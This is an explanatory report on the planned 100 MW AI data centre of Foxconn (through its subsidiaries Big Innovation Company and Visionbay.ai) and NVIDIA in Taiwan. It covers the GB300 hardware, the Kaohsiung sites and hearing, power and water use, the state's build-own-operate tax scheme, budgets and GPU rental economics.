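# Foxconn and NVIDIA's 100-megawatt AI supercomputing project in Taiwan

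## What did Foxconn and NVIDIA announce in May 2025?

Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and NVIDIA, an American chip designer, are building an AI supercomputer in Taiwan. They announced it on 19 May 2025, around the Computex trade show in Taipei, as a machine with 10,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The next day Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said the target was for the data centre to eventually be able to draw 100 megawatts (MW) of electrical power. The project has not yet reached that target. Foxconn's cloud subsidiary, Visionbay.ai, plans a 27 MW centre as a first phase, and began commercial operation of a 5 MW cluster in July 2026.

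Foxconn's formal name is Hon Hai Precision Industry, and the Taiwanese press usually calls it Hon Hai. It is the world's largest contract electronics maker, assembling products that other companies design and sell, such as the iPhone. By November 2025 it was also NVIDIA's main maker of AI racks, the cabinets of linked chips used in AI data centres, according to The American Bazaar. NVIDIA designs its chips but has other companies make them, chiefly the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC.

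Contract assembly brings in high revenue but little profit. *Taiwan's Fastest AI Supercomputer Goes To Foxconn*, an October 2024 analysis by The Next Platform, put Foxconn's 2023 revenue at about $192 billion and its profit at 2.3 percent of that. Running a supercomputer lets the company try a different business, renting out computing. Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys also builds NVIDIA's racks, and The Next Platform expected Foxconn to use what it learned from running the machine to sell whole clusters to other firms.

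### The announcements of 19 and 20 May

In a joint release, reproduced in Semiconductor Digest's *Foxconn Builds AI Factory in Partnership with Taiwan and NVIDIA*, the companies promised an "AI factory" with 10,000 Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Big Innovation Company, a Foxconn subsidiary, would provide the computing, and the intended users included Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council and TSMC.

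"AI factory" is NVIDIA's name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, explained the term in his Computex keynote: "You apply energy to it, and it produces something incredibly valuable" (NVIDIA, 2025). He was referring to tokens, the fragments of text or other data that a model reads and generates.

In its own release the same day, Foxconn (2025) added that Big Innovation Company would be the first NVIDIA Cloud Partner in Taiwan, but did not repeat the figure of 10,000. NVIDIA Cloud Partners run data centres equipped with NVIDIA chips, networking and software, and sell access to them. Foxconn would therefore both make NVIDIA's racks and run them for paying customers.

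Some of that access was to go through DGX Cloud Lepton, an online marketplace that NVIDIA launched at the same show. Developers use it to rent GPUs from many cloud companies, by the hour or on long contracts, and can choose the GPUs' region. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton for GPU Access across Multi-Cloud Platforms* (2025) listed Foxconn among the first ten suppliers, along with specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda. Foxconn did not say how much of the Taiwanese machine would go on this international market and how much would be kept for local users.

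Neither company named a site, a price or a completion date on 19 May. Liu gave some of these details in his own keynote a day later. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Foxconn Says AI Data Centre With Nvidia To Have 100 MW* (2025), which carried the Reuters report, he said that Foxconn would build the centre in phases, partly in the southern port city of Kaohsiung and possibly in other places with enough electricity. The 10,000-GPU figure came from the 19 May announcement and the 100 MW figure from Liu's keynote. Neither company said how many GPUs the full 100 MW would hold, so the total can't be assumed to be 10,000.

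### From one chip to 139 racks

AI developers use GPUs because training or running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and GPUs can do many parts of that work at the same time. NVIDIA announced the Blackwell generation of GPUs in 2024. The chips for the Taiwanese machine belong to a later version, Blackwell Ultra, which has more memory and is faster at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI.

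A large model does not fit on one Blackwell Ultra GPU, which has 288 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 500 gigabytes even if each parameter occupies only four bits. At least two chips must hold the model, and in practice many more share it, because they must also store the text they are processing and intermediate results. The chips have to exchange those results constantly, and a chip is idle while it waits for data.

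Both releases name the GB300 NVL72, a rack that connects its GPUs so they can share a job with far less delay than if they sat in separate servers. By NVIDIA's specification, it holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 Grace processors, which are general-purpose chips that prepare data and assign work. The GPUs are joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection. Each GPU can move 1.8 terabytes a second over it, for the rack total of about 130 terabytes a second that NVIDIA quotes. Software still has to divide the job among the 72 GPUs, although NVIDIA describes the rack as one giant GPU.

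Data moves more slowly between racks than within one. Each GPU has a network connection of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second to the rest of the data centre. The NVLink figure adds up traffic in both directions, so the fair comparison is 900 gigabytes a second inside the rack against 100 outside it. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a job that exchange the most data within one rack. For the links between racks, the joint release listed NVIDIA's Quantum InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers, and Spectrum-X, a version of Ethernet adapted to AI.

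The chips sit close together to keep their connections short and fast, but 72 GPUs in one cabinet produce more heat than fans can comfortably remove. The racks therefore use liquid cooling, in which fluid flows past the chips and carries the heat away. NVIDIA says this also saves floor space. The company's product page describes the GB300 rack as fully liquid-cooled, but in June 2026 NVIDIA wrote that Foxconn's centre was being built with a "hybrid cooling architecture", which normally means liquid for some parts and air for others.

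If all 10,000 GPUs go into GB300 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 each, the project will need 139 racks, with about 5,000 Grace processors and 2.9 petabytes of GPU memory. In their joint release, the companies promised "Blackwell Ultra systems, including" that rack, so the project could also use other designs, such as the HGX B300, a server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's June 2026 update still gave the number of GPUs as 10,000 and named only the GB300 NVL72.

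### The Kaohsiung plan of 2024

The two companies had already promised Taiwan a Blackwell supercomputer the year before. At Computex on 4 June 2024, Liu announced an "advanced computing center" in Kaohsiung with 64 racks and 4,608 GPUs, to be completed by 2026 (Foxconn, 2024). The racks were to be GB200 NVL72s, the first Blackwell version of the same design. Chen reported in *Hon Hai, Nvidia to build advanced computing center* (Taipei Times) that the project would be in the Kaohsiung Software Park and that Foxconn would not say how much it planned to invest.

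More detail came that October at Foxconn's annual technology day. Caulfield wrote in *Foxconn to Build Taiwan's Fastest AI Supercomputer With NVIDIA Blackwell*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, that construction had begun. A first phase would be running by mid-2025 and the whole machine in 2026. The Next Platform guessed that the hardware would cost $220 million, based on its own estimate of $3.4 million a rack.

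Caulfield also gave the figure of "over 90 exaflops of AI performance", which has been used to describe the project since. An exaflop here is a billion billion calculations a second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that. Spread over 4,608 GPUs, 90 exaflops is about 20 petaflops each, which matches NVIDIA's specification for the chip. But that specification applies only under two conditions.

One condition is that the figure applies to numbers stored in four bits, a format called FP4 that can represent only 16 different values. Neural networks tolerate such coarse rounding surprisingly well, especially when a finished model is answering questions, but the errors would soon ruin a weather simulation. The other condition is sparsity. If half of the numbers in a table are zeros in a fixed pattern, the chip can skip them, and NVIDIA counts the skipped calculations as done. Without counting them,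 the rating halves from 92 exaflops (The Next Platform's more exact total) to 46.

These figures are not comparable with scores in the TOP500, the standard ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its test, Linpack, measures how quickly a machine solves a large system of equations. The rules, given in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, require 64-bit arithmetic throughout and exclude methods that start at lower precision and refine the answer afterwards. TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) lists El Capitan, an American machine, as the June 2025 leader, with 1,742 petaflops, or 1.7 exaflops. The Next Platform calculated that the Kaohsiung design would peak at 207 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, about a thirteenth of El Capitan's theoretical peak, even though Foxconn's figure of 90 exaflops is about fifty times El Capitan's Linpack score.

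For the 2025 machine, the gap between the two kinds of arithmetic is much wider because NVIDIA removed most of the 64-bit capacity from Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA rates a GB200 rack at 2,880 teraflops (2.88 petaflops) for 64-bit arithmetic and a GB300 rack at 100 teraflops (0.1 petaflops). The following comparison of the two plans uses NVIDIA's current ratings for both racks.

| | 2024 plan | 2025 plan |
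|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4,608 | 10,000 |
| Racks | 64 GB200 NVL72 | about 139 GB300 NVL72 |
| Peak in FP4, with sparsity | 92 exaflops | about 200 exaflops |
| Peak in 64-bit arithmetic | 184 petaflops | about 14 petaflops |

The 10,000-GPU design would be better than Taiwania 2, the Taiwanese state supercomputer of 2018, for training language models, but worse for simulating typhoons. In 64-bit arithmetic, which such simulations use, it would fall slightly short of the 15.3-petaflop peak that The Next Platform gives for Taiwania 2. Foxconn's promise of "one of Taiwan's most powerful supercomputers" makes much more sense for AI work than for the scientific computing that the word "supercomputer" used to imply.

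Foxconn did not say whether the May 2025 plan replaced the 2024 one or enlarged it, and neither release of 19 May mentions the earlier centre. Liu came closest to linking the two in his keynote. Asia Business Daily's *Foxconn and Nvidia to Build Massive AI Data Center* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had met Huang a year before, that they had been discussing how to build an AI factory, and that the data centre was the result. Computex 2024 was a year before, which suggests one continuing project. But the chips had changed, their number had more than doubled, and Foxconn's main emphasis had shifted from its own factories, electric vehicles and smart-city products to computing for the whole island.

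Foxconn did install at least a little of the older hardware. TOP500 lists a 2025 Foxconn system in Kaohsiung that uses GB200 chips and has a 64-bit peak of 12 petaflops. By NVIDIA's ratings, that is about four racks, compared with the 64 in the plan. Most likely, Foxconn installed a small part of the 2024 design and then moved the rest of the plan to the newer chips, but this is an inference.

### Big Innovation Company and Visionbay.ai

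The name of the operator, a Foxconn subsidiary, also changed. In May 2025 Foxconn wrote that it "is establishing" Big Innovation Company to build the AI factory, so the subsidiary was new or not yet fully formed. The joint release sometimes called it Big Innovation Cloud.

Six months later, at its technology day on 21 November 2025, Foxconn introduced a subsidiary called Visionbay.ai (亞灣超算). 劉玟妤, a reporter for the Taiwanese financial news site Anue, described it as the group's company for supercomputing centres and cloud services, renting out GPUs and selling the accompanying software. Its chief executive, 姚延宗, announced the 27 MW centre, with the same GB300 NVL72 racks that Foxconn had promised in May. By June 2026 the larger project was also under the Visionbay.ai name. Washinmura's *Foxconn's Visionbay.ai Partners with NVIDIA to Drive AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026), a short digest of a press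 release, reports that Visionbay.ai and NVIDIA are working on a 100 MW data centre.

Visionbay.ai is certainly a company, not just a brand. Its legal name, 亞灣超算股份有限公司, appears as the applicant for the 27 MW site in the minutes of a public hearing that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) held in Kaohsiung in July 2026 (*「徵求民間自行規劃申請參與 AI算力中心 BOO 案」公聽會會議紀錄*, 2026). Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster* calls it a subsidiary of Hon Hai.

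It is unclear whether this subsidiary is the same legal entity as Big Innovation Company. Both names refer to a Foxconn subsidiary with the same role and the same NVIDIA hardware, so Foxconn may have renamed the first company or set up a second one and moved the project there. A shared registration number would show that they are the same company.

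## What has been built, where, and how far is it from 100 megawatts?

By early December 2026, Foxconn had announced the opening of 5 MW of the kind of computing it promised in May 2025. The 27 MW first phase was still under construction in June 2026, and neither Foxconn nor NVIDIA appears to have announced its opening since. Foxconn has not named sites for the rest of the 100 MW.

### Why Liu planned to build in phases

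Young Liu said in his Computex keynote that Foxconn would build the 100 MW in stages, beginning with 20 MW and "then add another 40". Asia Business Daily reported that the timing of the remaining 40 MW would depend on Taiwan's power infrastructure. Liu called power "a very critical resource in Taiwan" but said "I don't want to use the word 'shortage'", according to Deccan Chronicle.

Three days earlier, on 17 May 2025, Taiwan had shut down its last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant in the far south, because its 40-year licence had expired. The reactor could supply about 950 MW. In a referendum that August, most voters supported restarting the plant, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of eligible voters. In November 2025 the economics ministry accepted an assessment by Taipower, the state electricity company, that a restart was feasible, but safety inspections still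 had to come first.

Foxconn's 100 MW is about a tenth of that reactor's output and about 0.25% of Taiwan's peak demand of roughly 40,000 MW. Taiwan could probably generate enough for this one project, but delivering that much power to a particular place is harder, especially in the north, which uses more electricity than it generates and relies on transmission from the rest of the island. In 2024, Taipower halted new connections above 5 MW north of Taoyuan, a city next to Taipei, according to the business news site MoneyOval. The planned first phase is more than five times that limit.

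Kaohsiung is near the other end of the island, so the restriction does not apply there. Foxconn may have had other reasons for choosing the city, since it announced its earlier supercomputer there in June 2024.

### The 27 MW first phase

By November 2025, Liu's 20 MW first step had become a 27 MW centre. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said it would cost US$1.4 billion and be ready by the first half of 2026. *Hon Hai to build Nvidia GB300-powered data center in Taiwan next year* (Chung and Huang, 2025) reported that Visionbay.ai planned to install 144 "GB300 platforms". If each is a full 72-GPU rack, the total would be 10,368 GPUs.

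This is almost certainly the 10,000-GPU machine from the May announcement. The chip counts are nearly the same, and in June 2026 NVIDIA gave the same price, $1.4 billion, for Foxconn's 10,000-GPU centre.

NVIDIA wrote then, with the first half of the year almost over, that the centre "is being built". Shu and Chen had given a later date from the start, reporting in *Foxconn-Nvidia to build local AI compute center for SMEs*, in the trade publication DIGITIMES, that it would open in the second half of 2026.

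Visionbay.ai has applied to build the data centre in a former steel works in the Linhai industrial park, in Kaohsiung's Xiaogang district. It applied under a build-own-operate (BOO) scheme, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) announced in April 2026. Under the scheme, a private company builds, owns and runs infrastructure that the state recognises as public. On 17 July 2026, Visionbay.ai was still answering residents' questions about the site at a hearing in the park's service centre (MODA, 2026).

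The hearing concerned the BOO application, not a construction permit, so it does not prove that building work had yet to start. But the application process was still unfinished. CNA's *AI算力中心BOO案 首波2業者申請共投資近430億* (2026), from Taiwan's national news agency, reported on 23 July that two applicants had passed the initial check of their qualifications. Earlier that month, CNA had reported that the government expected a contract by the end of the year.

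### What residents asked

The hearing minutes published by the ministry (數位發展部) are the most detailed public account of the site. Most of the questions came from 陳阿子, the elected head of Shanming, a nearby neighbourhood. She asked how much power the centre would use in its first phase and when complete, whether it would need a new substation, and whether Taipower had promised in writing that households would not lose out.

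Visionbay.ai replied that this was its "first-phase site", that it would use 27 MW, and that Taipower had already approved the supply by letter. It did not say how much power the completed project would use or answer the question about the substation. It said the site would use industrial electricity, separate from the household supply. The minutes give "161KW" here, probably a misprint for 161 kilovolts, a voltage Taipower uses for long-distance transmission. A customer connected at that voltage normally needs its own transformers to lower it, so the site may well need a substation of some kind.

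陳阿子 also asked how many tonnes of water the centre would use each day and whether its waste water would run into a nearby creek. Visionbay.ai said the centre would use about 80 tonnes, presumably a day, and that a special coolant would circulate inside the machine rooms. It promised to connect to the park's sewers and to have its waste water tested before discharge, but did not provide the test data she had requested.

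Eighty tonnes a day is low for a data centre of this size. Many data centres cool by evaporating water, and removing 27 MW of heat entirely that way would take about 950 tonnes a day, about twelve times Visionbay.ai's figure. The figure is plausible if most of the heat goes into the outside air through radiators. These use little water, but in a city as hot as Kaohsiung they need more electricity for fans and sometimes for chillers.

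陳阿子 described the building as an old plant leased from Long Ching Steel (龍慶鋼鐵) and asked whether it could support the equipment and withstand an earthquake. The company said that the data centre would have only one storey because the equipment was heavy, and that a structural engineer and an architect had certified the calculations. It planned to keep the batteries outdoors in separate containers, each with its own fire detectors and gas extinguishing system, so that a fire in one would be less likely to spread.

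張貴財, an architect and urban planner whom the ministry had invited as an expert, expected little effect on local power and water but was less sure about flooding. He asked whether it was enough to design for a 25-year flood, which has a 4 percent chance of happening in any given year, and advised the company to check. The minutes include no reply to this from Visionbay.ai. MODA told residents that any promises the company made would go into its contract, with penalties for breaking them.

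Some of those present welcomed the project. One resident, a Mr Li, said the steel works had already used power and water and caused pollution, and a computing centre could be an improvement. He expected more such centres in southern Taiwan and wanted the government to set common standards for them.

### Three sites in Kaohsiung

Linhai is the third location in the city that reports have linked to Foxconn's plans. The 2024 supercomputer was planned for the Kaohsiung Software Park, in the redeveloped harbour area of Asia New Bay (亞灣), whose Chinese name is also part of Visionbay.ai's. In May 2025, Asia Business Daily placed the new data centre on Foxconn's "smart manufacturing campus" in Kaohsiung. Foxconn does not seem to have explained the changes.

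Electricity is a likely reason for the choice of site. Steelworks use a lot of it, so an industrial park that serves them should have stronger grid connections than an office district. Leasing also means Foxconn doesn't have to construct a building, although the floor, cooling and electrical systems still need extensive work.

### What is already running

On 31 July 2026, two weeks after the hearing, Foxconn said Visionbay.ai had begun commercial operation of a 5 MW cluster. Focus Taiwan reported that more than 90 percent of the cluster's capacity was already in use. That probably means customers had reserved the capacity, since rented GPUs are not always busy.

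The cluster uses Blackwell Ultra chips, like the planned centre, but in HGX B300 servers with eight GPUs each. A job that would fill one GB300 rack has to run across nine of these servers, over a slower network. The difference matters much less for smaller jobs.

According to Visionbay.ai's announcement, published by the electronics trade site I-Connect007, the servers use liquid cooling and NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand network. The cluster has a "2N" design, with two complete sets of essential equipment, such as power supplies, so that one can take over if the other fails. Visionbay.ai called it the largest HGX B300 installation in Taiwan.

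The cluster also passed NVIDIA's Exemplar Cloud validation for training AI models. The tests run language models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, to check computing speed, network efficiency and stability over long runs. Visionbay.ai said it was among the first ten organisations worldwide to pass, and the second in Asia. NVIDIA runs the scheme and supplies the chips, so the result is not really the "independent assurance" for customers that Visionbay.ai called it, but it is good evidence that the cluster works about as well as NVIDIA's design should.

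Visionbay.ai did not say how many GPUs the cluster has, but its power allows a rough estimate. *NVIDIA HGX B300*, a specification from the server maker GIGABYTE, describes a system with 576 of these GPUs in 18 racks that draw up to 70 kW each. That is about 2.2 kW per GPU, so 5 MW could run about 2,300. However, GIGABYTE's system is air-cooled, and the 2.2 kW excludes cooling and other equipment elsewhere in the building. At the 2.7 kW per GPU planned for the 27 MW centre, the cluster would have about 1,850.

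The company did not give a location either. The cluster is probably not in the Linhai steel works, since nobody in the recorded discussion on 17 July mentioned a working cluster there and the hardware is different. It could be in northern Taiwan, because 5 MW does not exceed Taipower's reported limit. Foxconn also has not said whether the cluster counts towards the 100 MW.

Foxconn also has two older, much smaller machines in Kaohsiung. TOP500 lists one from 2024 with H100 GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, and one from 2025 with GB200 chips. The entries do not give the number of GPUs, but their core counts allow an estimate. Each count is the sum of the CPU cores and the streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of circuits that make up each GPU.

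- **The 2024 machine:** Each server has two processors with 56 cores and eight GPUs with 132 blocks, for a total of 1,168. TOP500 lists 18,688 cores, which is exactly 16 servers, or 128 GPUs.
- **The 2025 machine:** Each GPU has 148 blocks and shares a 72-core processor with one other GPU, which makes 184 cores per GPU. The listed total of 52,992 gives exactly 288 GPUs, or four racks.

Chung and Huang reported that Neo Yao (姚延宗) of Visionbay.ai cited the same number of GB200 racks in November 2025. The two older machines together need only about 0.6 MW before cooling, so they barely change the total.

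### How many GPUs would 100 MW hold?

The 10,000 GPUs are for the first phase, and 100 MW is the capacity Foxconn hopes to reach eventually. If 10,000 GPUs need 27 MW, or 2.7 kW each, 100 MW would power about 37,000.

A Blackwell Ultra GPU draws at most about 1.4 kW. The rest of the 2.7 kW per GPU covers other processors, the network, storage, cooling, electrical losses and perhaps some spare capacity.

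Another project in Taiwan gives a similar result. The Star's *GMI Cloud to build $500 million AI data centre in Taiwan* (2025) describes a centre planned by the American company GMI Cloud, with about 7,000 GPUs of the same kind in 96 racks, which would draw around 16 MW. That is about 2.3 kW per GPU, and at that rate 100 MW would power about 43,000 GPUs.

The rack's power rating is also consistent with these figures. Server makers commonly quote 130 to 140 kW for a GB300 NVL72, so Visionbay.ai's 144 racks would draw about 19 to 20 MW, leaving 7 or 8 MW of the 27 for everything else. The racks' draw is also very close to the 20 MW that Liu originally gave for the first phase. He may have been counting only the computers, while Visionbay.ai gave the supply for the whole site. If his 100 MW also leaves out cooling, the finished project could hold about 51,000 GPUs.

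| | GPUs | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 machine (H100) | about 128 | under 0.2 MW before cooling | on the TOP500 list |
| 2025 machine (GB200) | about 288 | about 0.5 MW before cooling | on the TOP500 list |
| HGX B300 cluster | about 1,850 to 2,300 | 5 MW | in commercial operation |
| First-phase centre (GB300) | about 10,000 | 27 MW | no announced opening |
| Full target, if all GB300 | about 37,000 to 51,000 | 100 MW | no announced date |

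Foxconn is unlikely to end up building what the last row describes. NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, is already in production, and its GPUs draw more power than Blackwell's. If Foxconn uses them for later phases, 100 MW will power fewer GPUs, but together they will do more computing.

### News since the summer

Foxconn has kept the target. DIGITIMES's *鴻海 AI 世界先行棋* (2026), a feature on the company from around August, lists a "100 MW-class" supercomputing centre among the infrastructure for Foxconn's medical AI business, but gives no figure for how much of it is running.

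Dion Harris, a senior director at NVIDIA, made the most optimistic statement on 30 October 2026, at Foxconn's annual technology day. He said that Visionbay.ai's vision had become reality and that it was deploying more than 100 MW "in the region", according to Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026). This may not mean that Foxconn has met its target, because "deploying" can cover everything from signing contracts to switching on racks. The region may also be wider than Taiwan, as Visionbay.ai had said in July that it would expand across the Asia-Pacific.

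Foxconn and NVIDIA are also developing container-sized data centre modules with the computers, power equipment and storage already inside, which Harris said could cut development from months to weeks. He gave a hypothetical example of supplying 100 MW in eight weeks, but did not present it as a plan for Taiwan. Modules could help Foxconn with construction, but each site would still need a grid connection. The only Taipower approval Foxconn has publicly described is for the first 27 MW.

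## Who pays for the project, and who uses it?

Foxconn appears to be paying for the first phase by itself. On 27 October 2025 its board approved spending up to NT$42 billion (US$1.37 billion) on computing equipment between December 2025 and December 2026, all from its "own funds", according to Hon Hai's *Budget Proposal for the Procurement of Business-Use IT Equipment* (2025). The dollar figure comes from a Reuters report in The Star, *Foxconn to invest up to $1.37 billion in AI compute cluster*. Much less is public about the users. Visionbay.ai has paying customers for its 5 MW cluster but has not named them.

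### What the NT$42 billion buys

The money in Hon Hai's filing is almost certainly for the 27 MW centre, although the filing names no site. Visionbay.ai announced that centre less than four weeks later at nearly the same price, US$1.4 billion. In July 2026 CNA reported that the two companies still being considered for the government's build-own-operate (BOO) scheme planned to invest a combined total of nearly NT$43 billion. The other company's centre would draw only 1.1 MW, so nearly all of that sum must be for Visionbay.ai's site in Linhai.

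US$1.4 billion for 10,000 GPUs is US$140,000 each. That is far more than the price of a chip because it also covers each GPU's share of the rack, network and storage. Suppliers commenting on a government tender put the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack at about NT$230 million, or roughly US$104,000 per GPU, according to the Administration for Digital Industries' published replies, *114年度「數位產業跨域軟體基盤系統建置案」閱覽廠商意見回復*. At that price, Visionbay.ai's 144 racks would cost NT$33 billion, leaving NT$9 billion for everything else. Foxconn makes these racks and may well pay less, though its GB300 version is newer and probably more expensive.

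It is unclear whether the US$140,000 includes building work. The board approved only IT equipment, which would normally exclude transformers, pumps and the conversion of the steel works. MODA's assessment of the scheme's tax breaks, *數位建設之重大公共建設範圍稅式支出評估報告* (2026), includes an industry estimate that servers, network and storage make up about 78 percent of the cost of an AI centre, excluding land. If the NT$42 billion covers only that equipment, the whole centre would cost about NT$54 billion (US$1.8 billion). CNA's figure suggests a lower total.

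The budget may also cover more GPUs. Hon Hai wrote that it was for "an AI compute cluster and a supercomputing center", and the cluster could be the 5 MW one that opened in July 2026. If so, the budget covers about 12,000 GPUs, or around US$115,000 per GPU.

Foxconn does not appear to have published a budget for the full 100 MW. At the first phase's price of about US$52 million per megawatt, the whole project would cost about US$5.2 billion. In November 2025 Young Liu said Foxconn planned to spend US$2 billion to US$3 billion a year on AI, The Standard reported. At that rate the company could probably afford the project over several years, but Liu did not say how much of that spending would go to data centres in Taiwan.

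### What happened to the state's investment and TSMC's plans

In May 2025, it looked as though Taiwan's government would help pay for the project. Foxconn and NVIDIA wrote at the top of their joint release that the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) was "to Invest in Supercomputer". Further down, in the text Semiconductor Digest reproduced, they wrote only that NSTC "will use" the machine to provide cloud computing to Taiwan's technology sector. The council's minister, Wu Cheng-wen, looked forward to working with both companies but committed no money.

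No known budget line, purchase or rental contract connects NSTC to the machine. The council has instead funded its own facilities through the National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), which runs the state's supercomputers. At the same Computex, NVIDIA announced that ASUS was building NCHC a machine with over 1,700 H200 GPUs. That December, the centre opened a cloud computing site in Tainan, described in NCHC's *Realizing Sovereign AI under the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects* (2025). NCHC's tender documents show that it was preparing to build another AI data centre in spring 2026.

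MODA offers start-ups and software companies free computing through a different operator, Taiwan Smart Cloud (台灣智慧雲端服務), according to the Administration for Digital Industries' *115年算力平台使用申請須知* (2026). NSTC could still rent part of Foxconn's centre once it opens.

TSMC made a weaker promise. The joint release said its researchers "plan to leverage the system" for research and development, but gave no amount of computing, price or date. The July 2026 reports on the 5 MW cluster do not mention TSMC as a customer, and the larger machine it planned to use has no announced opening date.

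Foxconn wants the computing for its own factories, electric vehicles and smart-city products, and to train medical models and robots, according to DIGITIMES. One of the robots, Nurabot, carries medicines and specimens around hospitals.

### How the build-own-operate scheme works

The state may still contribute through tax relief. Under the BOO scheme, the operator of a computing centre pays less tax and in return provides some of its computing free or at a discount.

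On 30 March 2026, the finance ministry added AI computing facilities to the major public works that qualify for tax relief (National Development Council, *兆元投資創造公私協力三贏效益*, 2026). The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) then invited applications on 15 April, due by 14 May. Applicants had to invest more than NT$300 million, excluding land, and could use their own site or lease one. They also had to provide at least 15 petaflops of computing power in 32-bit arithmetic, keep off-site backups and plan for emergencies.

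A company needs only 180 GPUs, or two and a half racks, to meet the computing requirement of 15 petaflops, because NVIDIA rates a GB300 NVL72 rack at about 6 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. Foxconn's planned centre would have nearly sixty times the minimum. At US$140,000 per GPU, 180 GPUs would cost about NT$770 million, so a company that meets the computing requirement with these chips will also meet the investment requirement.

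Three companies applied. Visionbay.ai and 技算力, which belongs to the group that owns the server maker GIGABYTE, passed the qualification check, according to CNA's *AI算力中心BOO案推進 2業者通過資格審查將辦公聽會* (2026). MODA then held a public hearing on each site. Before they could sign contracts, the applicants still had to use their feasibility studies and investment plans to answer the comments from the hearings.

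CNA reported that the government expected to sign a contract by the end of 2026, but as of early December neither MODA nor Visionbay.ai appears to have announced one.

The government's forecasts for the scheme have also become more cautious. In June the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing (林宜敬), expected investment to pass NT$100 billion by the end of the year and provide more than 20,000 GPUs, CNA reported. A month later he expected it to pass that sum within one or two years, according to CNA's *林宜敬：AI算力中心BOO案 估1、2年內投資破千億* (2026). By September he was forecasting more than 10,000 GPUs within a year, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026). Visionbay.ai's centre alone would supply about 10,000.

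### What the tax relief is worth

MODA's assessment lists the main tax breaks. The operator can choose a five-year period in which it pays no ordinary corporate income tax, but Taiwan's minimum tax still applies, so its rate falls from 20 percent to 12 percent. It can also deduct part of its equipment spending from its tax bill, up to half the bill each year. Local governments can reduce its taxes on land and buildings.

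The most valuable tax break goes to the operator's corporate shareholders. A company that buys newly issued shares in the operator and holds them for four years can deduct up to 20 percent of the price from its own income tax. In MODA's model of a NT$1 billion centre, this deduction makes up NT$80 million of the NT$118 million in total relief. If Foxconn spent the whole NT$42 billion on new Visionbay.ai shares and all of it qualified, it could deduct up to NT$8.4 billion. Foxconn has not said how it is funding the subsidiary, so the actual figure could be much lower.

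Tax relief for the entire contract would cover only about a fifth of the income an operator loses in one year by giving computing away, based on MODA's own numbers, although MODA argues that the relief can make up for the loss. MODA assumes that public service reduces revenue by 30 percent, which is NT$600 million a year in the model.

The model sets a centre's yearly revenue at twice its construction cost, which is far too high. To earn that much, Foxconn's centre would have to charge more than US$30 an hour for each GPU, many times the usual rental price. Even with a tenth of that revenue, the model centre would give up NT$480 million over eight years of operation, still four times the relief. The bargain makes more sense for an operator with idle GPUs, because lending those out costs little more than the electricity.

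Foxconn had also decided to build before the scheme existed. Its board approved the money in October 2025, almost six months before MODA invited applications, so the state could end up giving tax relief for an investment Foxconn would have made anyway. A contract would give the state a binding promise of public computing in return.

A separate change makes it easier for Taiwan's insurance companies to invest in public works by reducing the capital they must hold against those investments. The amount depends on a risk factor, which the National Development Council gives as 1.28 percent for public works, compared with 17.25 percent for investments in five industries that the government favours.

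In a June 2026 letter to the financial regulator, MODA (2026) explained when an AI centre counts as public works for this purpose. The centre must add at least 1,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which two GB300 racks can reach by NVIDIA's highest rating. More than half of its use must be open to outside customers, which limits how much Foxconn could keep for its own factories and robots. No insurer is known to have invested in the project, but Foxconn could ask insurers to help pay for later phases.

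### How much computing the public would get

Visionbay.ai has promised some public-interest computing but has not said how much. At the July hearing, the neighbourhood head 陳阿子 asked how many permanent jobs local people would get, and whether the company would fund scholarships and community events. According to MODA's minutes, the company replied that it welcomed qualified local applicants and was already recruiting in Kaohsiung, but it gave no number. It offered computing instead of money, and said it would discuss with the ministry whether to give priority to students at local institutions such as National Sun Yat-sen University.

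技算力 was more precise. It told its own hearing, in Tucheng in northern Taiwan, that it would give away 25 percent of its computing, according to MODA's minutes. But its centre would use only 1,101 kW, and a quarter of that is about 275 kW. Visionbay.ai could give away about the same amount with 1 percent of a 27 MW centre.

MODA has not yet settled who would receive the free computing. Residents in Tucheng asked whether the government or the companies would distribute it, and how much would go to schools, industry and disadvantaged groups. Officials said they were still working this out, and that a centre's commercial side had to make money before it could support the public side.

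### Renting out the chips

Visionbay.ai has signed the first long-term leases for the 5 MW cluster, according to CNA's *鴻海亞灣超算啟用 全台最大輝達HGX B300 AI集群營運* (2026), but has not published their length or price. The customers' names are not available either, so it is impossible to tell how many, if any, belong to the Foxconn group.

NVIDIA argues that chips improve too quickly for most companies to justify building their own data centres instead of renting. Alexis Bjorlin, an NVIDIA vice president, said at Foxconn's 2025 technology day that renting "may offer a far better return on investment" and lets companies adjust their computing as their business changes. This argument is reasonable for a company that needs a few hundred GPUs for six months, but one that keeps the same number busy for years may do better by owning them. NVIDIA also has an interest in promoting its cloud partners, which buy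 its chips in bulk.

Renting moves much of the risk of owning chips that lose value from customers to Foxconn, though long leases move some of it back. To recover US$140,000 per GPU in five years, Foxconn would need to charge about US$3.55 an hour for each GPU if customers paid for 90 percent of the available time, or US$5.33 if they paid for only 60 percent. Both figures leave out electricity, staff and profit.

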